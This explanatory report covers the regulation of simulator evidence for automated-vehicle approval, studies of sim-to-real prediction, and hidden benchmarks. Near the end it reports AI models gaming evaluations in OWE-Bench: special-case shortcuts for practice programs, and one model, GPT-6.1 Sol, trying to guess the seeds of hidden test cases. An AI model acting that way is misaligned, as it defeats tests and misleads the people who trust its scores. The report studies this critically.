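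Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified countries that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it from that date.

The global regulation takes effect more slowly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, explains that countries in the 1998 agreement should begin the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. The United States belongs to this agreement, so the June vote did not by itself change American law.

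Both texts leave a lot to the manufacturer. A co-chair of the drafting group described them as relying more on safety management, monitoring on the road and the safety case than on strict tests with pass marks, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record from the UN commission that hosts the forum. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

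For simulators, the approach is close to that of the EU's Part 4. According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to describe their simulation tools, state their assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of fidelity but asks for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators, and so has a commercial interest in strict readings of the rules. A late amendment, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), was part of the text that went to the vote and supports London's reading on one point, since it requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

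Regulation No. 185 also requires the manufacturer to state its method, measures and targets for coverage, the extent to which tests represent the conditions a car will meet. The assessor then checks whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, but the quoted wording is clear.

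This partly answers Sifakis's objection that self-driving has no accepted coverage criterion. A manufacturer can no longer just report billions of simulated miles. But it still chooses its own criterion, so two companies can both reach their targets while testing very different things.

A guidance document will fill in some of the detail. The May 2026 draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), covers frameworks for assessing a simulator's credibility and adds no new obligations. A later version went to the forum in November, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption.

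Other vehicle rules may follow the same model. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to base general rules for virtual testing on the automated-driving text, according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). They had not yet agreed on safety margins, levels of credibility or the skills auditors need.

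The International Organization for Standardization has its own scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, with three levels: performance, development process and usage. Part 4 of the EU regulation has requirements in all three areas, through its rules on validation, on release management, and on scope and staff.

### Tuning against the simulator that supplies the evidence

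Part 4 does not prohibit tuning a car's software to the simulator that provides the evidence for the car's approval. A manufacturer could try 200 versions of its software in one release of the simulator, keep every change that raised the score, and submit the final version's results. Part 4 would require it to store that simulator release and trace the submitted results to it, but not to mention the other 199 versions. Its documents could therefore look the same as those of a company that had passed on its first attempt.

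The uncertainty analysis covers errors in the data, the settings and the structure of the model, but not the selection bias that grows with the number of versions a team tries. A manufacturer could calculate its safety margin exactly as Part 4 requires and still leave this bias out.

Validation can miss the problem too, since a more accurate simulator can still produce worse controllers, as Singh found. If a manufacturer validates its simulator on ordinary driving and then trains a controller that drives in an unusual way, the manufacturer may learn little from the results about the situations that controller gets the car into. Repeating part of the validation in those situations, with the finished controller, would help.

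A rule could require manufacturers to log their simulator runs and to take their final evidence from scenarios, or preferably a simulator, not used in development. Banning tuning completely would be a mistake, because finding and fixing failures is much of what simulators are for.

The paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 that Foretellix quotes don't contain such a rule. Under them, the assessor checks the tests for coverage, consistency and relevance, and a heavily tuned controller could do well on all three. A proposal for the guidance document, SAE's *ADS* (2026), would come closer by letting an assessor who found the manufacturer's testing insufficient ask for evidence from additional scenarios or variations. Separate confirmatory tests would check whether the manufacturer's results were accurate.

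GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an October paper from the European Commission on the next phase of the UN's work. The existing items that the paper lists for further consideration include the suitability of tests for the safety case and how manufacturers generate evidence.

The EU regulation has other substantial protections outside Part 4. It does not allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness physical tests that suit the vehicle's intended use, such as keeping in lane, braking for a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h, and reacting when another vehicle cuts in. A controller that exploits unrealistic tyre grip in the simulator loses that advantage on a test track.

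The authority also chooses combinations of test parameters, such as the car's speed, the position of a target and the curve of the road, and it can request additional scenarios. Manufacturers can practise the types of scenario, which are public, but a car that copes with every speed and distance in the permitted range has the ability the regulation is meant to ensure. Because the authority chooses the parameters independently, it is harder to pass by preparing for a few exact cases.

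But physical tests are too few to reveal rare failures. If a car passes 50 independent tests, its failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. The regulation mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible safety target. Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years for 1,500 cars that each drive ten hours a day. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on simulation and the manufacturer's reasoning for rare events, where tuning is hardest to detect.

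Monitoring after approval can catch some of what the tests miss. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and show each year that the car's performance on the road is consistent with its pre-launch assessment. These checks should reveal a large gap between simulated and real results, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

An authority that suspects tuning can check for it before approval, and version control makes this much easier. It could ask for the stored simulator and run the submitted controller on new scenarios of the same difficulty. A sharp drop in score would suggest overfitting. To learn whether the controller exploits the simulator's physics, the authority would have to repeat some of the simulated tests with a real car, preferably those in which the controller behaves most unusually. Part 4 allows but doesn't require the authority to physically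 test the complete simulation tool.

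## First dispute: do simulated results predict real ones?

Regulators and manufacturers rely on simulation for events that are too rare to test on the road, so they need to know whether a controller that passes in a simulator would also pass in reality. People disagree about what evidence would show this. Some engineers trust a simulator if it closely reproduces recordings of the real system, such as a car's path, speed and camera images. Others trust it only if controllers rank in the same order, or pass and fail the same tests, as they do in reality. Sceptics hold that the final judgement must be based on real tests. Sifakis is close to this view, giving no weight to simulated miles unless companies tie them to real driving.

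The answer also depends on what the simulator has to predict. An engineer may want to know which of two software versions is better, whether a car will stop for a particular pedestrian, or how many crashes to expect in a year. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that these uses need different evidence. A simulator that added 20 points to every controller's score would still rank them correctly, but its estimates of failure rates would be badly wrong.

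### Does the winner in simulation also win in reality?

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well its results predict real ones, and less by how realistic it looks. They studied Habitat, a simulator of building interiors that had been used in a research competition that year. In the task, a robot is given the coordinates of a goal and must drive past obstacles and stop within 20 centimetres of it, in at most 200 steps.

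The team made a 3D scan of a laboratory and loaded the copy into Habitat. They then ran nine controllers in both places, using a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot in the real room. For each controller they plotted the real score against the simulated one and calculated the correlation:

ρ = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(r_i − r̄)² )

Here s_i and r_i are the simulated and real scores of controller i, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all controllers. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means the simulated score is almost no help in predicting the real one.

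The team measured the success rate and a second score that also rewarded short routes. On the second score, a robot that reached the goal by a path twice as long as necessary earned half a point. With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

Much of the problem came from the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Controllers trained by trial and error had learned to exploit this by sliding around obstacles, through places a real robot could not go, and some of their routes were shorter than any a real robot could take. Controllers benefited from sliding only as much as they had learned to use it, so it distorted their ranking as well as their scores.

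The team then searched for settings that raised the correlation, and a few simple changes were enough:

| | Competition settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for route score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of controllers in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Even after the changes, the simulator put about one pair of controllers in seven in the wrong order. With only nine controllers, a correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97, by the usual approximation. Because the team chose the settings for their high correlation, a new set of controllers would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

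A high correlation can also hide a simulator's failure to rank good controllers correctly. Suppose three good controllers score 80%, 82% and 84% in simulation and 74%, 72% and 70% in reality. The simulated ranking is backwards, and the correlation is −1. If the developer adds a fourth controller that scores 10% in simulation and 5% in reality, the correlation rises above 0.99. A developer choosing between good controllers needs a correlation calculated from those controllers alone.

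*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) gives a more extreme example of how much the settings matter. It compared neural networks that turn camera images into compact descriptions for a robot to act on. In four tasks, on a robot arm and a three-fingered robot, scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, meaning that networks that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. When the researchers built simulations that mirrored the real set-ups, the correlation was 0.895. This supports people who want simulators to match reality closely, although the researchers had to compare simulated and real results to show that the general benchmark was misleading.

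### When less detail works better

More physical detail doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, a 2022 study led by Joanne Truong, one of Kadian's co-authors, four-legged robots navigated better in the real world when their controllers had trained in a simulator with less physical detail. The simpler simulator moved the robot's body as the controller commanded, while the detailed one also calculated how the legs moved and touched the ground.

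Truong and colleagues gave two reasons. The detailed simulator was slow, so controllers got less practice in it. Its physics was also inaccurate, and controllers overfitted to the inaccuracies. A controller that finds its way around a building only chooses a direction and a speed, because separate software on the real robot moves the legs. The simulated legs were therefore much like Jakobi's filler, and leaving them out gave the controller less to exploit.

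This result is about training, so it doesn't show that a crude simulator is good enough for testing. A simulator can't reveal a failure that depends on something it leaves out. If the real robot slips on wet tiles, a simulator that doesn't model its feet won't show the slip.

### Comparing verdicts on small cars

A ranking is of little use for predicting whether a particular car will pass a particular test. To find out, researchers have to run the same test in simulation and in the real world. Several have done so with small model cars, which cost little to crash.

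In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks on a one-sixteenth-scale car and a simulated copy of it. The networks learn to keep a car in its lane by imitating a human driver. In normal driving, their steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, but the cars' paths were not. Small differences can add up over a drive.

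The team also ran 642 simulations in which they either degraded the camera images or altered them to cause errors in the networks. Degraded images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the real car than in the simulator, so the simulated results gave false confidence. Images altered to cause errors were much more effective in the simulator, where the failures they caused did not match those of the real car.

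The real car couldn't measure its position in the lane directly, so the team trained another network to estimate it from camera images. They trained that network on simulated images that software had made to look real. The team checked the network's estimates against human measurements, but some of the difference between the paths may come from errors in the estimates.

The simulations were still useful. The networks' uncertainty in simulation helped predict which real tests would end without a failure, and Stocco and colleagues found that developers could use it to halve the number of physical tests.

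Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find where such differences come from by swapping simulated parts for real ones. They tested a small car in four ways:

- **Software only:** the car, its sensors and the room are all simulated.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** a real car drives around a real room, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
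- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its own sensors, and the test system inserts virtual obstacles into their data.
- **Real:** the car, the sensors and the obstacles are all real.

They ran two kinds of driving software. An end-to-end network turned camera images directly into driving commands, after training on 50 real laps. A modular system used a depth sensor to detect obstacles and then planned a path around them. The easy course had obstacles on straight stretches, while the hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A further course was in a different room, with a background the network had never seen. The table gives the number of failed runs, where a failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane:

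| Software and course | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

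Across all combinations of software and course, the systems failed in 5 of 29 simulated runs (17%) and 7 of 29 real ones (24%). The simulator did not predict which combinations would fail, even though the totals alone make it look only slightly optimistic. All the simulated failures came from one combination, which succeeded in every real run. The real failures came from two other combinations that never failed in the simulator.

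The study also shows why a close match to recorded motion isn't enough. The simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. Using a real car with simulated images removed this error, but the end-to-end network still failed every run on the hard course because it still received simulated images. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 and mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

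To find out why the modular system had failed, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, so the original failures must have come from detecting the obstacles. The simulator had made detection too easy by supplying ideal sensor data.

People who favour fidelity can fairly reply that mixed reality worked because its images were realistic. The two camps seem to disagree partly about whether to improve fidelity or compare outcomes first. Fidelity matters in whatever the controller depends on, but the engineers learned only by comparing outcomes that images mattered more than steering in this case.

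Each cell covers three to eight runs of one model car on simple indoor tracks. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size cars. Mixed-reality testing also needs a car, a track and real time, so it can't replace a simulator that runs thousands of tests in parallel.

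### Trusting simulators that agree

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than comparing one with reality, and it often exposes disagreement. In 2020, Borg and colleagues tested one driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that some failures come from the simulator rather than the system under test.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, give an example with a 70-metre road that has three bends. The same lane-keeping software stayed in its lane in a simulator called Udacity but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG. The three researchers treat a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all three simulators, and they built a method called MultiSim to find such failures:

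1. Generate a set of random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of its segments.
2. Run the driving software on every road in two simulators, and record how far the car strays from the centre of the lane in each.
3. Favour roads on which the car strays far in both simulators, by similar amounts, and which differ from the roads already tested.
4. Combine and alter the best roads to make new ones, and repeat until the time runs out.
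5. Rerun a selection of the failures five times in the third simulator, and count a failure as valid only if the car fails every time.

Across three lane-keeping systems, an average of 70% of the failures MultiSim selected were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. Part of this advantage comes from the definition of a valid failure, which has to occur in all three simulators. A road selected by MultiSim has already failed in two of them, while a road from a single-simulator search has failed in only one. A fairer comparison is with digital siblings, an earlier method that searches separately in two simulators and then exchanges the results, which reached 65%.

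The best pair of simulators also depended on the software being tested. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping network and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third. A team that picked its pair using one system could get many invalid failures with the next.

The main weakness of using a second simulator is that it can share the first one's errors. Suppose each simulator wrongly passes 10% of the scenarios in which the real car would fail. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass only 1% of those scenarios. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If they are identical, the second simulator adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%.

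The three simulators in this experiment were similar. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. All three showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, because the researchers had matched the scenery to make the comparison fair. Agreement among them is therefore not evidence about driving in rain or on roads with worn lane markings. The failures counted as "valid" also occurred only in simulation, not on a real car.

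Searching for agreement between simulators can also discard real failures. If one simulator models glare and another doesn't, a crash caused by glare will appear only in the more accurate one, and MultiSim will classify it as a quirk of that simulator. The method removes false alarms well, but a manufacturer that ignored every failure on which simulators disagreed would increase its false confidence.

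### Choosing a simulator for each test

SimFusion saves time by running a test in a simple simulator when a detailed one is likely to give the same verdict. The simple simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and uses a basic model of the car's motion. It runs a test between 1.8 and 4 times as fast as the detailed one. Before the search begins, SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict when their verdicts will match. During the search, it runs a scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier puts the probability of a match above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.

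Sorokin and colleagues tried this on two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles, in scenarios such as a pedestrian crossing the road and a car cutting in. On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, while running 31% fewer detailed simulations. Its lead over a version that replaced the classifier with a random choice between the simulators was only 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. Much of SimFusion's gain over the detailed simulator alone therefore seems to come from mixing in tests from the less detailed one, with the classifier adding a useful but smaller improvement.

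In this study, the simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Most of the agreement was therefore on tests that the car passed. Two simulators that each independently failed a random 10% of scenarios would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure when failures are rare, which is when manufacturers depend on simulation most.

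The team also took a sample of scenarios that the classifier had sent to the simple simulator and the car had passed, and reran them in the detailed simulator. There, the car failed 20% of them in the pedestrian test and 16% in the highway test. SimFusion can still serve its purpose of finding many failures quickly, but this would be a serious error rate for approving a car. It fits the earlier point that a simulator good enough for training can be too crude for judging. The detailed simulator also served as the reference, so nobody knows how many of its own results would hold on a road.

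### What 235 studies measured

Evidence on real outcomes is thin across the field. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 driving studies and found that 179 of them (76%) try to reduce the reality gap. Of those 179, 76 also measure the gap and 103 do not, though most of the 103 test their method in some way. Another 56 studies only measure the gap.

The mapping sorts the main measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Sensor comparisons are the most common, with 107 studies. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report how often the system passed, failed or handed back control.

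Measuring several things in one study still doesn't show how they are connected. An error in the sensor data matters to a test only if it changes how the car drives and that change alters the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a better image may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error near a braking threshold can turn a pass into a fail. In the earlier braking example, the simulated car stopped 0.7 metres short of the obstacle. At 50 km/h, braking a tenth of a second later adds 1.4 metres, so the car would hit it.

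The mapping doesn't record how many studies trace an error through to a verdict. It counts publications without judging how well their methods work. Failed attempts may have gone unpublished, and the search left out industrial reports, so companies may have better evidence than the literature suggests. Outsiders can check little of the published work, since 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

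Independent confirmation is also scarce, since Andrea Stocco is an author of both small-car studies, both studies of combined simulators and the mapping. The work is careful and reports results unfavorable to simulation, but other teams should repeat it with other cars.

### What would settle the matter

The sceptics are right that simulation alone isn't enough, since in the small-car tests the simulator was wrong about every combination that failed. But real tests alone can't establish how often rare failures occur. It is better to use real tests to measure how far people can trust simulated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public collections of paired runs, in which the same software faces the same scenario in simulation and in reality. These collections would report all four combinations of pass and fail, and separate routine scenarios from close calls.

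To help study overfitting, such a collection should also include systems that developers have tuned in the simulator. The small-car studies used hand-written software or networks that had learned by imitation. These systems had not been trained to raise a simulated score, so they had little opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. Kadian's controllers were trained on such a score and exploited those errors by sliding along walls. Singh's audit of the walking robot's simulators also tested controllers trained this way, but it used another simulator in place of the real robot.

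A direct experiment would take one controller and test it before and after tuning, on the same scenarios in both worlds. The results might look like this invented example with 100 scenarios:

| Simulated verdict, real verdict | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 70 | 83 |
| Pass, fail | 5 | 12 |
| Fail, pass | 10 | 2 |
| Fail, fail | 15 | 3 |

The simulated pass rate rises from 75% to 95%, but the real one rises only from 80% to 85%. Tuning has made the car better but a simulated pass less trustworthy. The share of simulated passes that were wrong rose from 7% (5 of 75) to 13% (12 of 95). A manufacturer that had validated its simulator with the earlier version would be relying on an outdated error rate.

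One hundred scenarios would be too few to establish such a difference. If the two sets of results were independent, the team would need around 400 simulated passes for each version, each with a matching real run, to detect a rise from 7% to 13% fairly reliably. The same test can also give different results when repeated, so the team would have to run at least some scenarios several times. That is expensive with full-size cars but feasible with small ones. If heavy tuning did not raise the share of wrong passes, manufacturers would have good reason to rely on a simulator they had validated once. If it did, they would have to repeat the comparison with the finished controller.

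## Second dispute: does restricting access work, and what does it cost?

Organisers can limit developers' chances to tune against the judging simulator, in case tuning makes a simulated pass less trustworthy. Supporters of such limits expect scores to fall on fresh hidden tests, and to fall further for developers who tuned more. Sceptics expect small falls that have little to do with how much a developer tuned.

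A lower score on the hidden test is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because the hidden test may be harder. Suppose a team that made one trial run drops from 90% to 80%, and a team that made a thousand drops from 95% to 85%. Both fell by 10 points, so the second team's extra tuning probably didn't cause its drop.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Kaggle contests, where entrants see their scores on a randomly chosen public part of the test set, but the final ranking is based on a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 entries.

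Public and private scores mostly agreed. In 33 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, private scores rose in step with public ones. The exception had a split that wasn't properly random. Among the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point. The difference was visible in two of the four, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

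There was still a slight sign of the overfitting that supporters of restricted access predict. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split alone would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. Gaps that were unlikely to arise by chance were most common among the top tenth of entries and least common among teams' first entries, which teams had not yet tuned on feedback. But some test sets had hundreds of thousands of examples, so even a tiny gap could be unlikely to arise by chance.

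Individual teams can do worse. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of a test makes results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because every Kaggle contest they studied already hid the test answers and limited how often entrants could submit. The study found that overfitting was usually small under those rules, but it didn't test what would happen without them.

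### Why simulators may be different

A Kaggle entrant gets one number per submission, while a developer with a copy of the simulator used for judging can run it millions of times and give every score to a training algorithm. The algorithm then searches for anything that raises the score, and it searches harder than most human competitors do.

Simulated tests also tend to be small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. Some of the contests where they found unusually large gaps had only 90 to 209 examples in one part of the test, although they attribute those gaps to noise and poor splits rather than tuning. The hidden driving and household tests described below range from 10 routes to 2,000 episodes.

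Hidden scenarios also share the simulator's inaccurate physics, a problem that Kaggle's real data doesn't have. *Habitat* (2019), for example, explains that its navigation challenge tested uploaded agents in buildings they had never seen. This could expose a controller that had memorised floor plans, but not one that had learned to exploit the simulator's physics by sliding along walls.

### Secret routes and unseen homes

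CARLA is an open driving simulator with a public leaderboard that tests driving software on secret routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes the first version of the leaderboard, which used ten routes in two secret towns. Each entry drove every route five times in each of two kinds of weather. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. The best scores rose from about 10 to between 70 and 80 in three years.

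Some of that progress didn't carry over to public routes. One earlier set of changes gained 19 points on the secret routes and lost 2 on a public set. Two versions of Jaeger and colleagues' own system scored 9 points apart on the secret routes (53 and 62) but only 1 point apart on the public ones (69 and 70). These results could mean that developers were fitting their systems to the ten secret routes, or that the public routes left out something important. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see the secret routes.

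Jaeger and colleagues also resubmitted the code that leading teams had released. Interfuser's score fell from the reported 76 points to 34, TCP's from 70 to 48, and TransFuser's from 61 to 55. The routes were the same both times, so these drops don't measure overfitting to the routes. A secret test can confirm that a submitted program earned its score, but it can't show why. In this case, the released code may have differed from what the teams originally entered.

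A separate experiment gives a clearer reason to withhold towns. Jaeger and colleagues' system scored 70 in two towns it had never seen, and 90 in the same towns when its training included them. A test in familiar towns would therefore have overstated its ability in new ones by about 20 points.

More recent driving papers often report results on public routes. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses three public sets of routes, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) uses two. Both use Bench2Drive, whose routes are in towns already used to train the systems. Results on public routes alone can't show a gap between public and secret routes.

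In Habitat's 2021 challenge, robots had to find a named type of object in a home. *BEyond observation* (2021), a report by one of the teams, lists success rates on a small trial set and on the main test. The top three teams' rates fell from 27% to 21%, from 23% to 10% and from 13% to 7%, and their order stayed the same. Overfitting could explain these drops, but the main test also probably had more distant goals. The report's own entry never found an object on either set, yet it finished an average of 5.7 metres from the goal on the trial set and 10.2 metres away on the main test.

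The 2023 HomeRobot challenge, also in Habitat, required robots to find an object and move it to another piece of furniture. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes two hidden sets of unfamiliar homes and objects. Teams could submit ten times a day to the first set but only five times in total to the second, which was used to choose the finalists. If teams had overfitted to the first set, they should have scored lower on the second. The winning team, UniTeam, scored 10.8% on the second set but, according to *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024), only 2.0% on the first. KuzHum scored 2.4% and 2.8%. Teams may have submitted different versions of their systems to the two sets, so this is only weak evidence against overfitting.

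The organisers then ran the top three entries and their own two baseline systems on a real robot, three times each. UniTeam succeeded once, and the other two finalists never did. A baseline trained by reinforcement learning did best, succeeding twice after failing all 250 hidden simulated episodes. Those failures put its simulated success rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Even at 1.2%, the chance of at least two successes in three trials would be about 1 in 2,300. Yenamandra and colleagues call the simulation predictive because its winner also succeeded on the real robot, but it was badly wrong about this baseline, and restricting access to the hidden homes could not have corrected that.

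### Measured gaps in 2025 and 2026

Few published studies directly measure the gap in scores between public and hidden scenarios. One result comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated robot does 50 household tasks. For each task, the organisers published ten starting arrangements and kept ten others private. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's report, gives a score of 26%, with a "negligible difference" between the two sets.

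This supports the sceptics, but it was a mild test because the winning system learned mainly by imitating human demonstrations, not by optimising a simulated score. The simulator was also too slow for the team to try thousands of versions, as one full evaluation would have taken about ten days on a single machine. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports that the organisers nevertheless doubled the number of tasks to 100 and the number of private arrangements to 20 per task for 2026.

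*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gaps. It gave 14 AI models long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a program. The models could work with some test cases, but others were hidden. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, average scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The gap was 12 points without two tasks that deliberately tested transfer to new machines or regions.

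Cole and colleagues warn that such a gap is not in itself evidence of overfitting, since the hidden cases may be harder. For a task on designing concrete buildings, they checked this by scoring the best-known designs on both sets. The scores of the models' designs fell more than those of the reference designs, but about half of the extra drop was linked to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

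The nine tasks whose hidden cases were of the same kind as the visible ones give a fairer comparison. Their average gap was 10.6 points, but two tasks account for more than four-fifths of the total, and five had gaps of about 3 points or less. The gap was 25 points on a task to speed up a programming language, where one model built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the language as a whole. It was 54 points on a task to compress a database's history, where another model tested only patterns that its rules already handled. Overfitting seems to depend heavily on whether a task allows special-case solutions, which would explain why both sides can find examples.

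Hidden cases also changed the ranking of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which would have come fifth on the visible cases but came eighth on the hidden ones, with a gap of 35 points. The overall ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96. All the models had the same access, so these results don't show how much less they would have overfitted with more restrictions.

Some newer robot benchmarks try to detect cheating by comparing results on public and hidden layouts. *RoboDojo* (2026) runs every official entry on both the public layouts and randomised hidden ones, and excludes any entry whose success rates differ significantly between the two. *RoboColiseum* (2026) goes further by changing its hidden layouts with every submission. It presents its checks as design safeguards, and its published scores don't measure how well they work.

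### When cars recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a predictable emissions test but exceeded its limits on the road. Laboratories measured exhaust while a car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times.

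In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect on the road. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

The case shows that passing a fixed, published test can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, and that an independent measurement in real conditions can expose the difference. It doesn't show how often developers overfit by accident, because Volkswagen wrote the software to deceive. A controller can exploit a simulator's errors without detecting that it is in a test.

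Fuel consumption is a closer parallel to ordinary tuning. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the road tests, found that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. It attributed most of the increase to carmakers' growing use of loopholes in the test procedure. Carmakers could exploit these loopholes without software that recognised the test, because they had practised with the same test for years.

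Europe had started developing an on-road test before the scandal, and has required it for new car models since September 2017. The car carries portable instruments on public roads, in traffic and weather that nobody can fix in advance. The rules are public, so the test relies on variety and real driving rather than secrecy. It is also less exact than a laboratory test. Partly to allow for instrument error, the rules at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

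### What secrecy costs

Restricted tests slow debugging. Jaeger and colleagues waited up to four weeks for a CARLA result, while their own computers could run a similar amount of simulation in three to six hours. At four weeks per result, a team gets 13 a year, which makes both overfitting and learning from failures difficult. KuzHum learned that it was among the top three in HomeRobot's final simulated round, but received no details of its result.

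Much of the CARLA delay came from queues and from running the routes one after another, so it could be reduced while keeping the routes secret. Jaeger and colleagues found that no available practice set reliably predicted the leaderboard score, so they ask organisers to publish practice routes that match the secret ones.

Errors in a secret test can also go unnoticed for longer. When submitted software crashed on CARLA's server, the leaderboard gave it zero for the remaining routes without reporting the crash. One system scored 25 instead of its published 62 because it had run out of memory, and Jaeger and colleagues discovered this only because some other odd-looking figures led them to contact the organisers. By contrast, the code of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, is public, so *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) could show that the benchmark's scoring code included a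 term for driving in the correct direction that was missing from the published formula.

Hidden tests can also leak. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when a test is very small, entrants can more easily work out which examples belong to the public part. In OWE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to guess the random seeds that generated hidden cases. A correct guess would have given it the test while everyone else still believed it was secret.

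Keeping test scenarios hidden gives the organiser power over the entrants. Suppose an organiser runs 100 public and 100 hidden scenarios, and excludes any team whose two scores differ significantly at the usual 5% level. About one honest team in 20 would fail this check by chance, and it couldn't inspect the hidden scenarios to defend itself. The organiser may also have its own interests, particularly if the companies it tests pay for its services.

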